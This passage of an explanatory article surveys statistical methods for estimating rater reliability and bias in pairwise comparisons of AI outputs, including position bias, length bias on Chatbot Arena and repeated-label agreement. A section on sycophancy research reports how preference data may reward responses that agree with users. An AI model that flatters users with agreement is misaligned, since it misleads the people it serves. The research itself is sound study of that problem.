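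Errors of this size can make reliable raters look unreliable. If all 624 Passage workers had a β of 1 and each labelled 19 pairs with a difference of 1, about 69 of them would pick the better item 11 times or fewer, giving them a fitted β of 0.32 or lower. A developer who dismissed the workers with the lowest fitted β would mostly be dismissing people for bad luck.

The standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average for the group, and moves it further when the rater has fewer labels:

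shrunken β = w × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true β values across raters. Suppose the group mean is 1, τ is 0.3 and the estimate of β from a rater's own labels is 0.4. If the standard error of that estimate is 0.52, w is 0.25 and the shrunken estimate is 0.85. If the standard error is 0.29, the shrunken estimate is 0.69. With 1,000 labels it would be about 0.43, because the rater's own labels would then give a precise estimate.

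Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes a careless rater with few labels look nearly normal. The estimates also depend on the value they are shrunk towards. BoRaEM's prior pulls β towards 0, so a rater with hardly any labels is treated as choosing at random. This is cautious when many raters are spammers, but the group mean is a more natural centre for a trained workforce.

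### Comparisons of language models

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) applies a related model, BBQ, to people's judgements of AI outputs. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise chooses uniformly at random, so 1 − q is that rater's lapse rate. The model is the same as Crowd-BT except that it doesn't allow for reversed raters. The two methods also differ in their priors and fitting procedures, and a prior on q keeps BBQ's estimates stable when a rater has few labels.

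To test stability, Aczel and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of raters and checked how often each method put the same item first as a reference ranking did. On HUMAINE, a dataset of over 100,000 comparisons of language models, BBQ did so in 98.5% of samples. A Bayesian version of the plain Bradley-Terry model managed 97.4%, and Crowd-BT 82.7%. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of chatbot comparisons, all three methods were right every time. (The Crowd-BT figures come from Google Research's code, which Aczel and colleagues describe as a simplified version of the original.)

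The largest gains came from a study of image compression. With raters who had not passed a screening, BBQ found the top item in 61% of samples, against 32% for Crowd-BT and 24% for the plain model. With raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and displays, every method found it in at least 97% of samples, so a rater model could add little in this study when raters were well screened. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells ranking and rater-quality services and paid for the image study.

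### When unusual taste looks like noise

BBQ gave higher reliability scores to raters who agreed more with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.55 among the 50 screened raters and 0.72 among the 62 unscreened ones. Aczel and colleagues take this as evidence that the method identifies reliable raters. But a careful rater whose preferences differ from the majority's would also agree less with the final ranking and get a low score.

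Every model in this section has the same problem, because they all assume that raters share one set of rewards. Suppose that most raters put accuracy first and one rater, Mara, always picks the warmer answer. She judges 100 pairs in which the majority's rewards differ by 1, and the warmer answer is also the majority's favourite in 62 of them. Her fitted β is about 0.5. A rater who wants accuracy but often misjudges it could also pick the majority's favourite in 62 pairs, and the formula would give both raters' choices the same likelihood.

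If warmth and accuracy were unrelated, Mara's β would be near 0 and her votes would carry almost no weight. If warmer answers tended to be less accurate, her β would be negative, and each vote she cast for an answer would count against it. Crowd-BT would also reverse her votes, while BBQ, which does not model reversed raters, would ignore them.

This hardly matters on FaceAge, because which person is older doesn't depend on the rater's taste. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, with enough data, modelling each rater's reliability gives more precise rewards than ignoring it, if raters differ in reliability and the model is correct. Their example is couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes, and they explicitly assume that the couriers disagree because they differ in expertise, not in preference.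 That assumption is much harder to make about people who compare essays or advice.

More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of Mara's β, 0.5, more precise. Showing her the same pairs again would help, because she would nearly always repeat her choices, whereas a noisy rater with a β of 0.5 would repeat them only 53% of the time. A developer could also give her pairs where taste shouldn't matter, such as two equally warm answers, one with an arithmetic mistake. If she catches the mistakes, carelessness probably doesn't explain her other choices. With enough labels, the developer could fit separate rewards for her and check whether they predict her choices on new pairs.

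### Estimating the reliability of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these judges, like human raters, differ in reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each AI judge a positive β and estimate it together with the quality of the models being compared. They reject Crowd-BT's reversals because AI judges rarely prefer the worse answer consistently and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences in quality.

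To fix the scale, Xu and colleagues require the logarithms of the β values to add up to zero. A judge's β is therefore relative to the panel, and replacing some of the judges can change it. The method also produces confidence intervals for the β values and the quality scores. In simulations, the error in the estimated β values shrank with more comparisons at the rate the theory predicts. The BoRaEM tests did not include this check. When the simulations treated all judges as equal, the 95% intervals for the quality scores contained the true values less than 95% of the time. This got worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

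In a test on real outputs, ten AI judges compared answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. The ranking that accounted for each judge's reliability had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Accounting for reliability also moved GPT-4 from third to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up, Claude-v1, scored 0.725, with intervals of about 0.2 on either side, so the difference is too small to establish which was better.

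AI judges can each label thousands of pairs cheaply, so large standard errors are less of a problem than with human raters. But very poor judges can make the calculation unstable, and Xu and colleagues excluded a judge with a β near 0 in another dataset for this reason. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so one such judge can distort a scale that depends on the sum of the logarithms.

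An accurate judge can also get a low β. If most of the panel favours long answers, the fitted quality scores will include that preference, and a judge that ignores length will get a lower β because it disagrees with the panel. Checking the ranking against human votes only partly guards against this, since people may favour long answers too.

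## How are systematic biases estimated?

Researchers estimate a bias by adding a feature to the rater model and fitting its weight along with the rewards. They have to choose the feature in advance, because they can only find a bias towards something they recorded. How well they can separate the bias from the reward depends mostly on whether the feature is related to quality. Screen position is the easiest case, because a developer can assign it at random. Length and agreement with the user are much harder, because the AI system produces them together with the content.

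### A position intercept for each rater

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators in Crowdsourced Ranking*, gave each rater k a constant c, the *position intercept*, that pushes the rater's answers towards one side of the screen. If Y is +1 when the rater picks the left item and −1 when they pick the right one, the model is:

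Y = r(left) − r(right) + cₖ + random error

A positive c means the rater leans left. To estimate it, the developer must know which item was on which side and must have placed the items at random. The reward differences then average out to about zero over many pairs, so a rater's average answer is roughly their c. One volunteer who compared the ages of faces clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, which gives a c of about (90 − 270) / 360, or −0.5.

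The same idea fits into the logistic formula:

P(rater k picks the left item) = σ(βₖ × [r(left) − r(right)] + cₖ)

As with β, there are too few labels per rater to estimate c well for everyone. With 19 labels, the standard error of c in the logistic version is at least 0.46, so an unbiased rater could easily get an estimate of 0.8. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that c is zero for most raters and look for the exceptions.

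To limit false alarms, their method gives each rater a decoy variable that has the same statistical relationship to the other variables as the real intercept but no effect on the answers. As the fit gradually adds variables, the method records whether each rater's intercept or its decoy enters first. It estimates the number of false alarms from how many decoys enter first, and sets its threshold for flagging raters to keep the expected share of unbiased raters among those flagged near a target, here 10%. In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased raters, it found between 48 and 50 of the biased raters on average, and about 10% to 13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased.

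On real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 raters who compared ages, 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts and 36 of 340 who compared universities. Nobody knows how many of these raters were biased. One of the 36 had made a single comparison, too few to show a habit. In a study of image quality, Xu and colleagues examined the labels for one image and found that every rater who had always clicked the same side had clicked left, because the form had the left button selected by default.

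Counting how often a rater picks each side is not enough to detect bias. In the text comparisons, two raters each picked the left text in all six of their pairs. One of them agreed with the overall ranking on five pairs, so the harder text was probably on the left most of the time, and the method did not flag this rater. It did flag the other, who agreed with the ranking on only three pairs.

### The rater who always picks the left item

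Suppose Noor labels 20 pairs by clicking the left item every time. The developer has randomised the positions, and the better item is on the left in ten of the pairs, so Noor is right half the time. Crowd-BT therefore gives her a q of 0.5 and the β models give her a β of 0, as if she were flipping a coin. But someone flipping a coin would choose the left item all 20 times only about once in a million attempts.

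With a β of 0 and a c of 5, the logistic formula predicts that she will pick the left item 99.3% of the time and gives her whole record a probability of 87%. The position term thus reveals that her answers are perfectly regular. (The fit would keep raising c forever, since no finite value is the best one, so a prior or penalty has to stop it.)

This makes no difference to the ranking, because Noor's labels contain no information about the items under either description. It matters more for raters who have a habit but also look at the items. Suppose Omar has a β of 1 and a c of 1.5. When one item is better by 1, he picks it 92% of the time if it is on the left, but only 38% of the time if it is on the right. His overall accuracy is 65%, and a model without a position term would estimate his β at 0.62.

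Comparing the two cases gives the correct value of the position term, c. Omar's log-odds of picking the left item are 2.5 when it is the better one and 0.5 when it is the worse one. Swapping the items reverses the sign of the reward difference, d, but doesn't change the position effect. Half the difference between the two log-odds is therefore β × d, or 1, and half their sum is c, or 1.5. If the developer had always put a new model's answers on the left, Omar's preference for the left item would have looked like an advantage of the new model.

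### FactorBT: answers that ignore the items

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, describe raters who judge some pairs on their merits and answer others from irrelevant features. Their model, FactorBT, is a mixture of the two:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = gₖ × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − gₖ) × σ(wₖ × [x(A) − x(B)])

Here g is the share of the rater's answers that follow the reward, and w is the strength and direction of their reaction to the feature x. With several features, the model adds up their weighted differences. If w is zero, the second part is a coin flip and the formula is the familiar one with a lapse rate of 1 − g. Otherwise, FactorBT in effect lets lapses favor responses with more or less of the feature.

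The mixture and the intercept make different predictions about easy pairs. Suppose two raters both pick the left item 73% of the time when the items are equally good. One has a β of 1 and an intercept c of 1, and the other follows the reward in 54% of answers and clicks left in the rest. If the right item is better by 4, the first rater picks the left one 5% of the time and the second does so 47% of the time. The intercept therefore suits raters who fall back on a habit when they are unsure, and the mixture suits those who sometimes answer without looking at the items.

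Bugakova and colleagues object that filtering out raters with a position bias wastes their good labels. Xu and colleagues describe removing such raters, but the last step of their published procedure keeps the labels and refits the rewards with an intercept for each flagged rater. FactorBT keeps every rater, but the developer has to list the irrelevant features beforehand and record them for every pair. The model treats these features as irrelevant to the right answer. That is correct for screen position, but a developer who included length as one of them would be assuming that extra detail never improves an answer.

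In one test, Bugakova and colleagues compared FactorBT with other methods on a slightly larger version of the Passage data on reading difficulty, with 13,856 comparisons. They added simulated workers who always chose the first text, up to one for every real worker. Only FactorBT's accuracy held steady. FactorBT also did best with no simulated workers, which they took as a sign that the real workers had a position bias. That conclusion is doubtful because Crowd-BT did better than FactorBT on nearly the same data in the later BoRaEM tests.

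Two more tests used pages of search results. Bugakova and colleagues, who worked at the search company Yandex, recruited 194 workers for each test through its crowdsourcing platform, Toloka. These workers tended to favour Yandex, whose pages some could recognise by their design. In the first test, the workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won. The researchers also added varying shares of workers who always chose the left page, and only FactorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked Google higher at every share.

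In the second test, Yandex should have won, because Google's results answered a spoiled query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". The researchers added equal numbers of workers who always clicked left and workers who always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both ranked Yandex higher, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, even though it does not model bias. Bugakova and colleagues did not explain this. One possible reason is that the workers who always chose Yandex were always right in this test, so Crowd-BT would have scored them as reliable despite their bias.

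FactorBT also estimates each person's bias less precisely than it estimates rewards. In a simulation with 100 workers and about 40 labels each, the estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.92 with the true rewards, while the workers' estimated reactions to the two irrelevant features had correlations of 0.50 and 0.47 with their true reactions.

### BARP: a shift for a group of items

BARP, a model published in 2024, gives each rater a preference for or against a group of items:

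P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × [x(A) − x(B)])

Here x is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the others, so this is the ordinary bias term with a separate weight θ for each rater. If the group is photographs of men, a rater with a θ of 1 compares a man with a woman as if the man's reward were 1 higher. The shift cancels when both photographs show men. The developer must know which group each item belongs to, but not which group the raters favour.

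BARP estimated a θ value for each worker in the FaceAge comparisons, where workers picked the older of two people. The values formed a rough bell curve around zero, with some workers overestimating men's ages relative to women's and others doing the opposite. The people's real ages provided an independent check. Workers' θ values were related to how often they erred when comparing a man with a woman, but not to how often they erred when comparing two men or two women. This is good evidence that θ measured a bias in these workers.

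However, a curve centred on zero does not show that the workers were unbiased on average. If they all overestimated men's ages by the same amount, the model could fit their labels equally well by raising every man's reward. The labels show how raters' biases differ, but a bias that everyone shares can be mistaken for a real difference between the groups. Correcting for the individual differences with BARP also produced only a slightly better ranking than the plain Bradley-Terry model on FaceAge in the BoRaEM tests, perhaps because opposite biases had largely cancelled out.

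In simulations with 50 raters who each labelled 100 pairs, BARP estimated biases between −5 and 5 with a typical error of about half a unit. FactorBT did no better than the plain model when all the raters leaned towards the same group. But the simulated raters made their choices by BARP's formula, so the test favoured BARP.

### Do raters reward agreement with the user?

With language models, researchers usually can't randomise the feature of interest in data that already exist. They label the features of each response and fit a regression to the choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. The language model GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was more truthful, more authoritative, more in agreement with the user's beliefs,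 and so on for 23 features. Each feature φ was +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were similar:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a preference model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features and had a positive effect with the other features held equal. Truthfulness also had a positive effect.

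In this formula, features such as truthfulness, relevance and informativeness take the place of a separate reward r. The coefficient for agreement measures a bias only if these features capture everything that makes a response good. GPT-4 sometimes misjudges what is true, so if users are often right, the agreement coefficient will partly reflect truthfulness that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 was also asked which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Following a stated preference is often good service, so the coefficient mixes a bias with something that developers want.

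Sharma and colleagues checked how much unmeasured features might matter by refitting the model without each measured feature in turn. Agreement remained among the strongest features, although authoritativeness was sometimes stronger. This makes it less likely that the effect of agreement depends on a single unmeasured feature, but only if that feature resembles the measured ones.

They also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known, so choosing a false response was clearly an error. Crowdworkers saw a user's misconception with two responses, one that corrected it and one that agreed with it persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. However, they did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors may show that they were persuaded rather than that they liked being agreed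 with.

Newer work gives preference data a more limited role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applied a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid to the hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that part of the agreement effect in earlier studies reflected response quality, since agreeing with a user who is right is usually correct. Raters could still be biased toward agreement in particular subjects or kinds of conversation.

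*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example responses that developers use in an earlier stage of training. It measured how closely each kind of data matched a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in three models. The preference data scored higher for only one model, OLMo 3. The comparison is evidence about where in training models are exposed to sycophancy, but it does not estimate how strongly raters reward agreement when choosing between two responses.

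### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a widely noticed correction for length. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, was puzzled that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. It added *style control* to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

P(chatbot A beats chatbot B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s is a chatbot's strength, the z terms are the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text between the two answers, and the γ terms are the weights on those differences. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it, to measure relative rather than absolute differences. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

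LMArena repeated the estimate in April 2025 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answer as variables. The table shows the coefficients.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, length only | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 | 0.029 |
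| Bold text | 0.019 | – | 0.056 | 0.014 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of normalised extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56% if the chatbots are equally strong. The formatting effects are much smaller once length is in the model. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. Most of the apparent preference for length could likewise arise because longer answers tend to be better in some way that nobody recorded.

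Style control accounts for some differences in quality because it gives every chatbot its own strength s. A chatbot that writes long, excellent answers therefore doesn't by itself inflate the length coefficient, which comes from comparisons where the gap in length is unusual for the two chatbots. But s is an average, and a chatbot's longer answers may be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of a possible hidden factor, since it could make an answer both longer and more accurate. The length coefficient therefore combines any bias, any real preference for detail and any extra quality that comes with length.

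The correction changes the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The new ranking is fairer if raters preferred longer answers only because of a bias, but it penalises chatbots for being helpful to the extent that the extra length was useful.

Tone had a small effect by comparison. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, before adjusting for which chatbots wrote them. After adjusting for chatbot strength, length and formatting, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. LMArena warns that positive answers may simply be better answers.

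### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, describes its similar ranking in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users compared two responses during their ordinary conversations. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they also reflect differences between the models. Scale AI then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an intercept for screen position, an indicator for the model the user was already talking to, and controls for length, formatting and loading time. Length and formatting still had positive effects.

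Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, which is strange because few people want to wait longer. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, which would be a bias. It also allows that the controls may have missed something. Slower responses might be better in ways that the model doesn't measure, and the same gap could then affect the coefficient for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth after the length correction, and Scale AI attributes part of its early lead to "a user bias for longer responses", but the regression does not establish that this preference was a bias.

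Both rankings estimate one coefficient for all users, unlike the three models that have a separate coefficient for each rater. Scale AI would have struggled to estimate separate coefficients because about 60% of its participants made three comparisons or fewer.

Simpler measures can understate length bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%, and calls the bias consistent but modest. However, the two responses in most pairs were nearly the same length, so even raters with a strong preference for length could have produced a small average gap. The comparison also doesn't control for quality, so it can't show whether raters preferred length itself or something correlated with it.

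Some features combine style and content by definition. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) had software find features that describe a dataset and then fitted a linear preference model to 50 of them. On a dataset called SHP, "is longer and more detailed" had a coefficient of 0.170. On hh-rlhf, "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had one of 0.206. The other features in the model served as controls. Detail and clear structure are often real merits, so neither number can be read as a bias. (The coefficients are also not on the same scale as those from Chatbot Arena.)

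There is some evidence that people really want longer or shorter answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight than any other feature in participants' ratings, although the survey of their priorities had never mentioned it. Unprompted, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. A difference of one standard deviation in how often participants made requests about length also went with a difference of 0.78 rating points in the effect of length on their ratings. If a preference for long answers were only an error that people don't notice, their own requests would be unlikely to predict it. At least part of the length effect therefore seems to be a preference that belongs in the reward.

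*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is evidence of bias if a good answer is above all a correct one. Asking for separate scores on qualities such as accuracy improved the evaluations by language models but made no significant difference to those by crowdworkers. Comparing the ratings of short and inaccurate answers does not give a value for b, because a very short answer may also leave out information the reader needs. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers have to vary the length of a response at random while keeping its content the same.

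## What do repeated labels and disagreement reveal?

A developer who doesn't know which biases to look for can still collect more than one label for the same pair. The developer can then measure *test-retest agreement*, how often a rater makes the same choice when judging a pair again, and *inter-rater agreement*, how often two raters make the same choice on a pair. Neither measure requires knowing which item is better or recording features such as length. However, high agreement can mean either that the raters are right or that they make the same mistakes.

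### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Suppose that a rater picks A with probability p each time, and that earlier choices don't affect later ones. Two labels match if both favour A, which has probability p × p, or if both favour B, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Therefore:

P(two labels match) = p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters who each independently pick the better item with probability p = 0.9 agree in 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of cases. Two raters who share a strong bias and pick the worse item 90% of the time also agree in 82% of cases. Swapping p and 1 − p never changes the agreement rate, so agreement measures how predictable the choices are but not whether they are correct. The rate is lowest at p = 0.5, where labels match half the time.

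A researcher can also infer p, the probability that a rater picks the better item, from how often labels agree. If a fraction *a* of the labels match, then p is ½ + ½√(2*a* − 1) or ½ − ½√(2*a* − 1). Agreement of 68%, for example, implies that raters pick the better item either 80% or 20% of the time.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove this ambiguity. Cohen's kappa, a common corrected measure, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) simulated raters who gave yes-or-no labels and were wrong on 20% of the items that deserved a yes and 30% of those that deserved a no. Their kappa was 0.25. Raters with error rates of 80% and 70% would have the same kappa, because reversing every label doesn't change how often raters agree.

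The ambiguity also arises when developers score AI systems against human labels. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of the raters' labels are correct, so a perfect system matches 90% of them. A system that reproduces all of the raters' mistakes and adds the same number of its own also matches 90%, although only 80% of its answers are correct. Agreement with the raters therefore can't show whether a system has learned the task or the raters' errors.

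### Unstable raters and raters who differ

Test-retest agreement depends only on variation within each rater, while inter-rater agreement also depends on how raters differ from one another. To separate the two, let pₖ be the probability that rater k picks A on a given pair, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities across a large group. If repeated labels are independent:

test-retest agreement = average of [pₖ² + (1 − pₖ)²]

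inter-rater agreement = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

test-retest − inter-rater = 2 × variance of pₖ

The gap is therefore zero if every rater has the same p and grows as raters' probabilities spread out. The table shows five groups of raters.

| Raters | Test-retest | Inter-rater | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick the better item 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| All pick the worse item 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
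| All pick the better item 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Half pick the better item 90% of the time, half 50% | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| 70% of raters always pick the better item, 30% never do | 100% | 58% | 42 |

In the last three groups, the better item wins 70% of the labels and two raters agree 58% of the time, so a developer with one label from each rater couldn't tell these groups apart. Repeated labels show that the raters in the bottom row never contradict themselves. They might include people like Mara, the careful rater who always prefers the warmer answer.

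A gap doesn't show why raters differ. In the fourth row, it comes from mixing careful raters with people who guess. Resnick and colleagues describe another cause, in which raters consistently apply different standards, as liberals and conservatives might when judging the tone of a political text. Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, even though each could repeat their own choices perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest interviewing raters or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

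Clearer instructions may help if raters disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, but not if they understand it alike and want different things. Training a reward model only on the majority's choice discards the information that raters disagreed about the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of when annotators disagree, on this problem.

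A bias that all raters share equally does not widen the gap, as the second row shows. This is a serious limitation because an AI system gains most from biases that many raters share. If nearly everyone favours longer answers, both kinds of agreement can be high, and the developer may take the high agreement as a sign of good data.

It also matters whether the developer swaps the items when repeating a pair. Omar, the rater who leans towards the left item, picks the better item 92% of the time when it is on the left and 38% of the time when it is on the right. If the developer repeats his pairs without moving the items, Omar makes the same choice 69% of the time, and his habit looks like a stable preference. If the developer swaps them, Omar makes the same choice only 40% of the time. Independent labels with a constant p can't match less than half the time, so the 40% shows that the swap changed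 his choices.

### Memory of earlier answers

The formulas assume that the rater judges the pair afresh, but people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If they do this in a share m of the repeats, the observed figure is:

observed agreement = m + (1 − m) × [p² + (1 − p)²]

Suppose that every rater picks A 70% of the time, except that in 30% of repeats they remember their earlier answer and give it again. Memory raises test-retest agreement from 58% to 71%, and a researcher who ignored it would estimate that raters pick A 82% of the time. Inter-rater agreement stays at 58%, because raters don't remember each other's answers. Memory therefore creates a 13-point gap between test-retest and inter-rater agreement, even though the raters don't differ.

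In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each annotator saw three pairs again, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. For each of the three ratings, annotators gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of the 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point. When two different annotators rated the same pair, their scores were within one point in only 78% to 84% of comparisons.

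The gap suggests that the annotators had stable but different standards. But they might have remembered some pairs after only a dozen items, and even with no large changes in 24 repeats, the true rate of large changes could be as high as about 12%. The annotators also judged similarity, not quality, so their consistency may not carry over to preferences.

Longer delays reduce the influence of memory, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 items between the original and the repeat, and separate sessions where possible. They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But with 20 repeats and an agreement rate of 68%, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 88%, which is too wide to separate most careful raters from careless ones. In their cost example, five annotators each label 2,000 items and repeat 100 of them, which adds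 $250 to a $5,000 budget and narrows the interval to about nine points on either side.

### Preferences after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. Their test-retest agreement was 68.0%. If the probability of picking their usual favourite were the same for every pair, it would be about 80%.

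The 95% interval around the 68.0% is about 57% to 79%, but it should probably be wider because only ten people gave all the answers. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than reversals. Strong preferences were 15 points more stable, but this could be due to chance because the interval for the difference runs from −7 to 37 points.

The study can't measure the gap between test-retest and inter-rater agreement. Participants judged responses to their own queries that drew on their own memories, so nobody else rated the same pair from the same position. The retest also can't show whether a stable choice came from a real preference or a lasting bias, since someone who likes long answers in the first session will probably still like them in the retest.

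Repeats are nevertheless useful for judging a reward model, because they show how predictable people are. Participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences. If they were equally unsure about every pair, the best possible model would predict about 85% of their choices. If they were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest, it would predict only 74%. The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences in a larger set of 291 pairs, so it may have been close to the limit or some way below it. (The calculation ignores ties and memory.)

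### Do ratings and comparisons match?

Some developers ask raters to score each response separately instead of comparing two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same preferences. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and the researchers treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one. They independently collected direct comparisons of the same responses. The results matched in only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

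| Result from ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie. In 45.0% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, while the two methods favoured opposite responses in only 14.2%. When both gave a preference, they agreed 66% of the time. Overall agreement is still weak, since the methods matched in about 41% of all pairs and unrelated answers with the same overall frequencies would match in about 33%.

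Bansal and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between ratings and comparisons, but ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of it. They found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%, so changing the method produced no more disagreement than changing the person. Because the ratings and comparisons were collected independently, the experiment can't show how often one rater would contradict themselves.

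The annotators' explanations suggest that people sometimes apply different criteria. In one example, those who compared the responses preferred one because it was dense, while those who rated it separately marked it down for being dense. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which ratings favour dense responses and comparisons favour accurate ones. The evidence doesn't establish a consistent bias in either method.

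Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. This could mean that each reward model learned patterns specific to its type of feedback. But the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points in the second test, and the comparison dataset was nearly twice as large, which could explain why the model trained on comparisons did better in the first.

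### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

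| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rate per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These rates are hard to interpret. A robustness check on PRISM at the same similarity threshold found that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, and the paper doesn't clearly explain why the two pools differ. The software also matched only prompts, not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and a person who gives different scores to different answers isn't necessarily inconsistent.

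Requiring the same prompt, response and AI model left 44 cases, in which scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

- They called 25 cases *non-attitudes*, where the person probably had no preference to report. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
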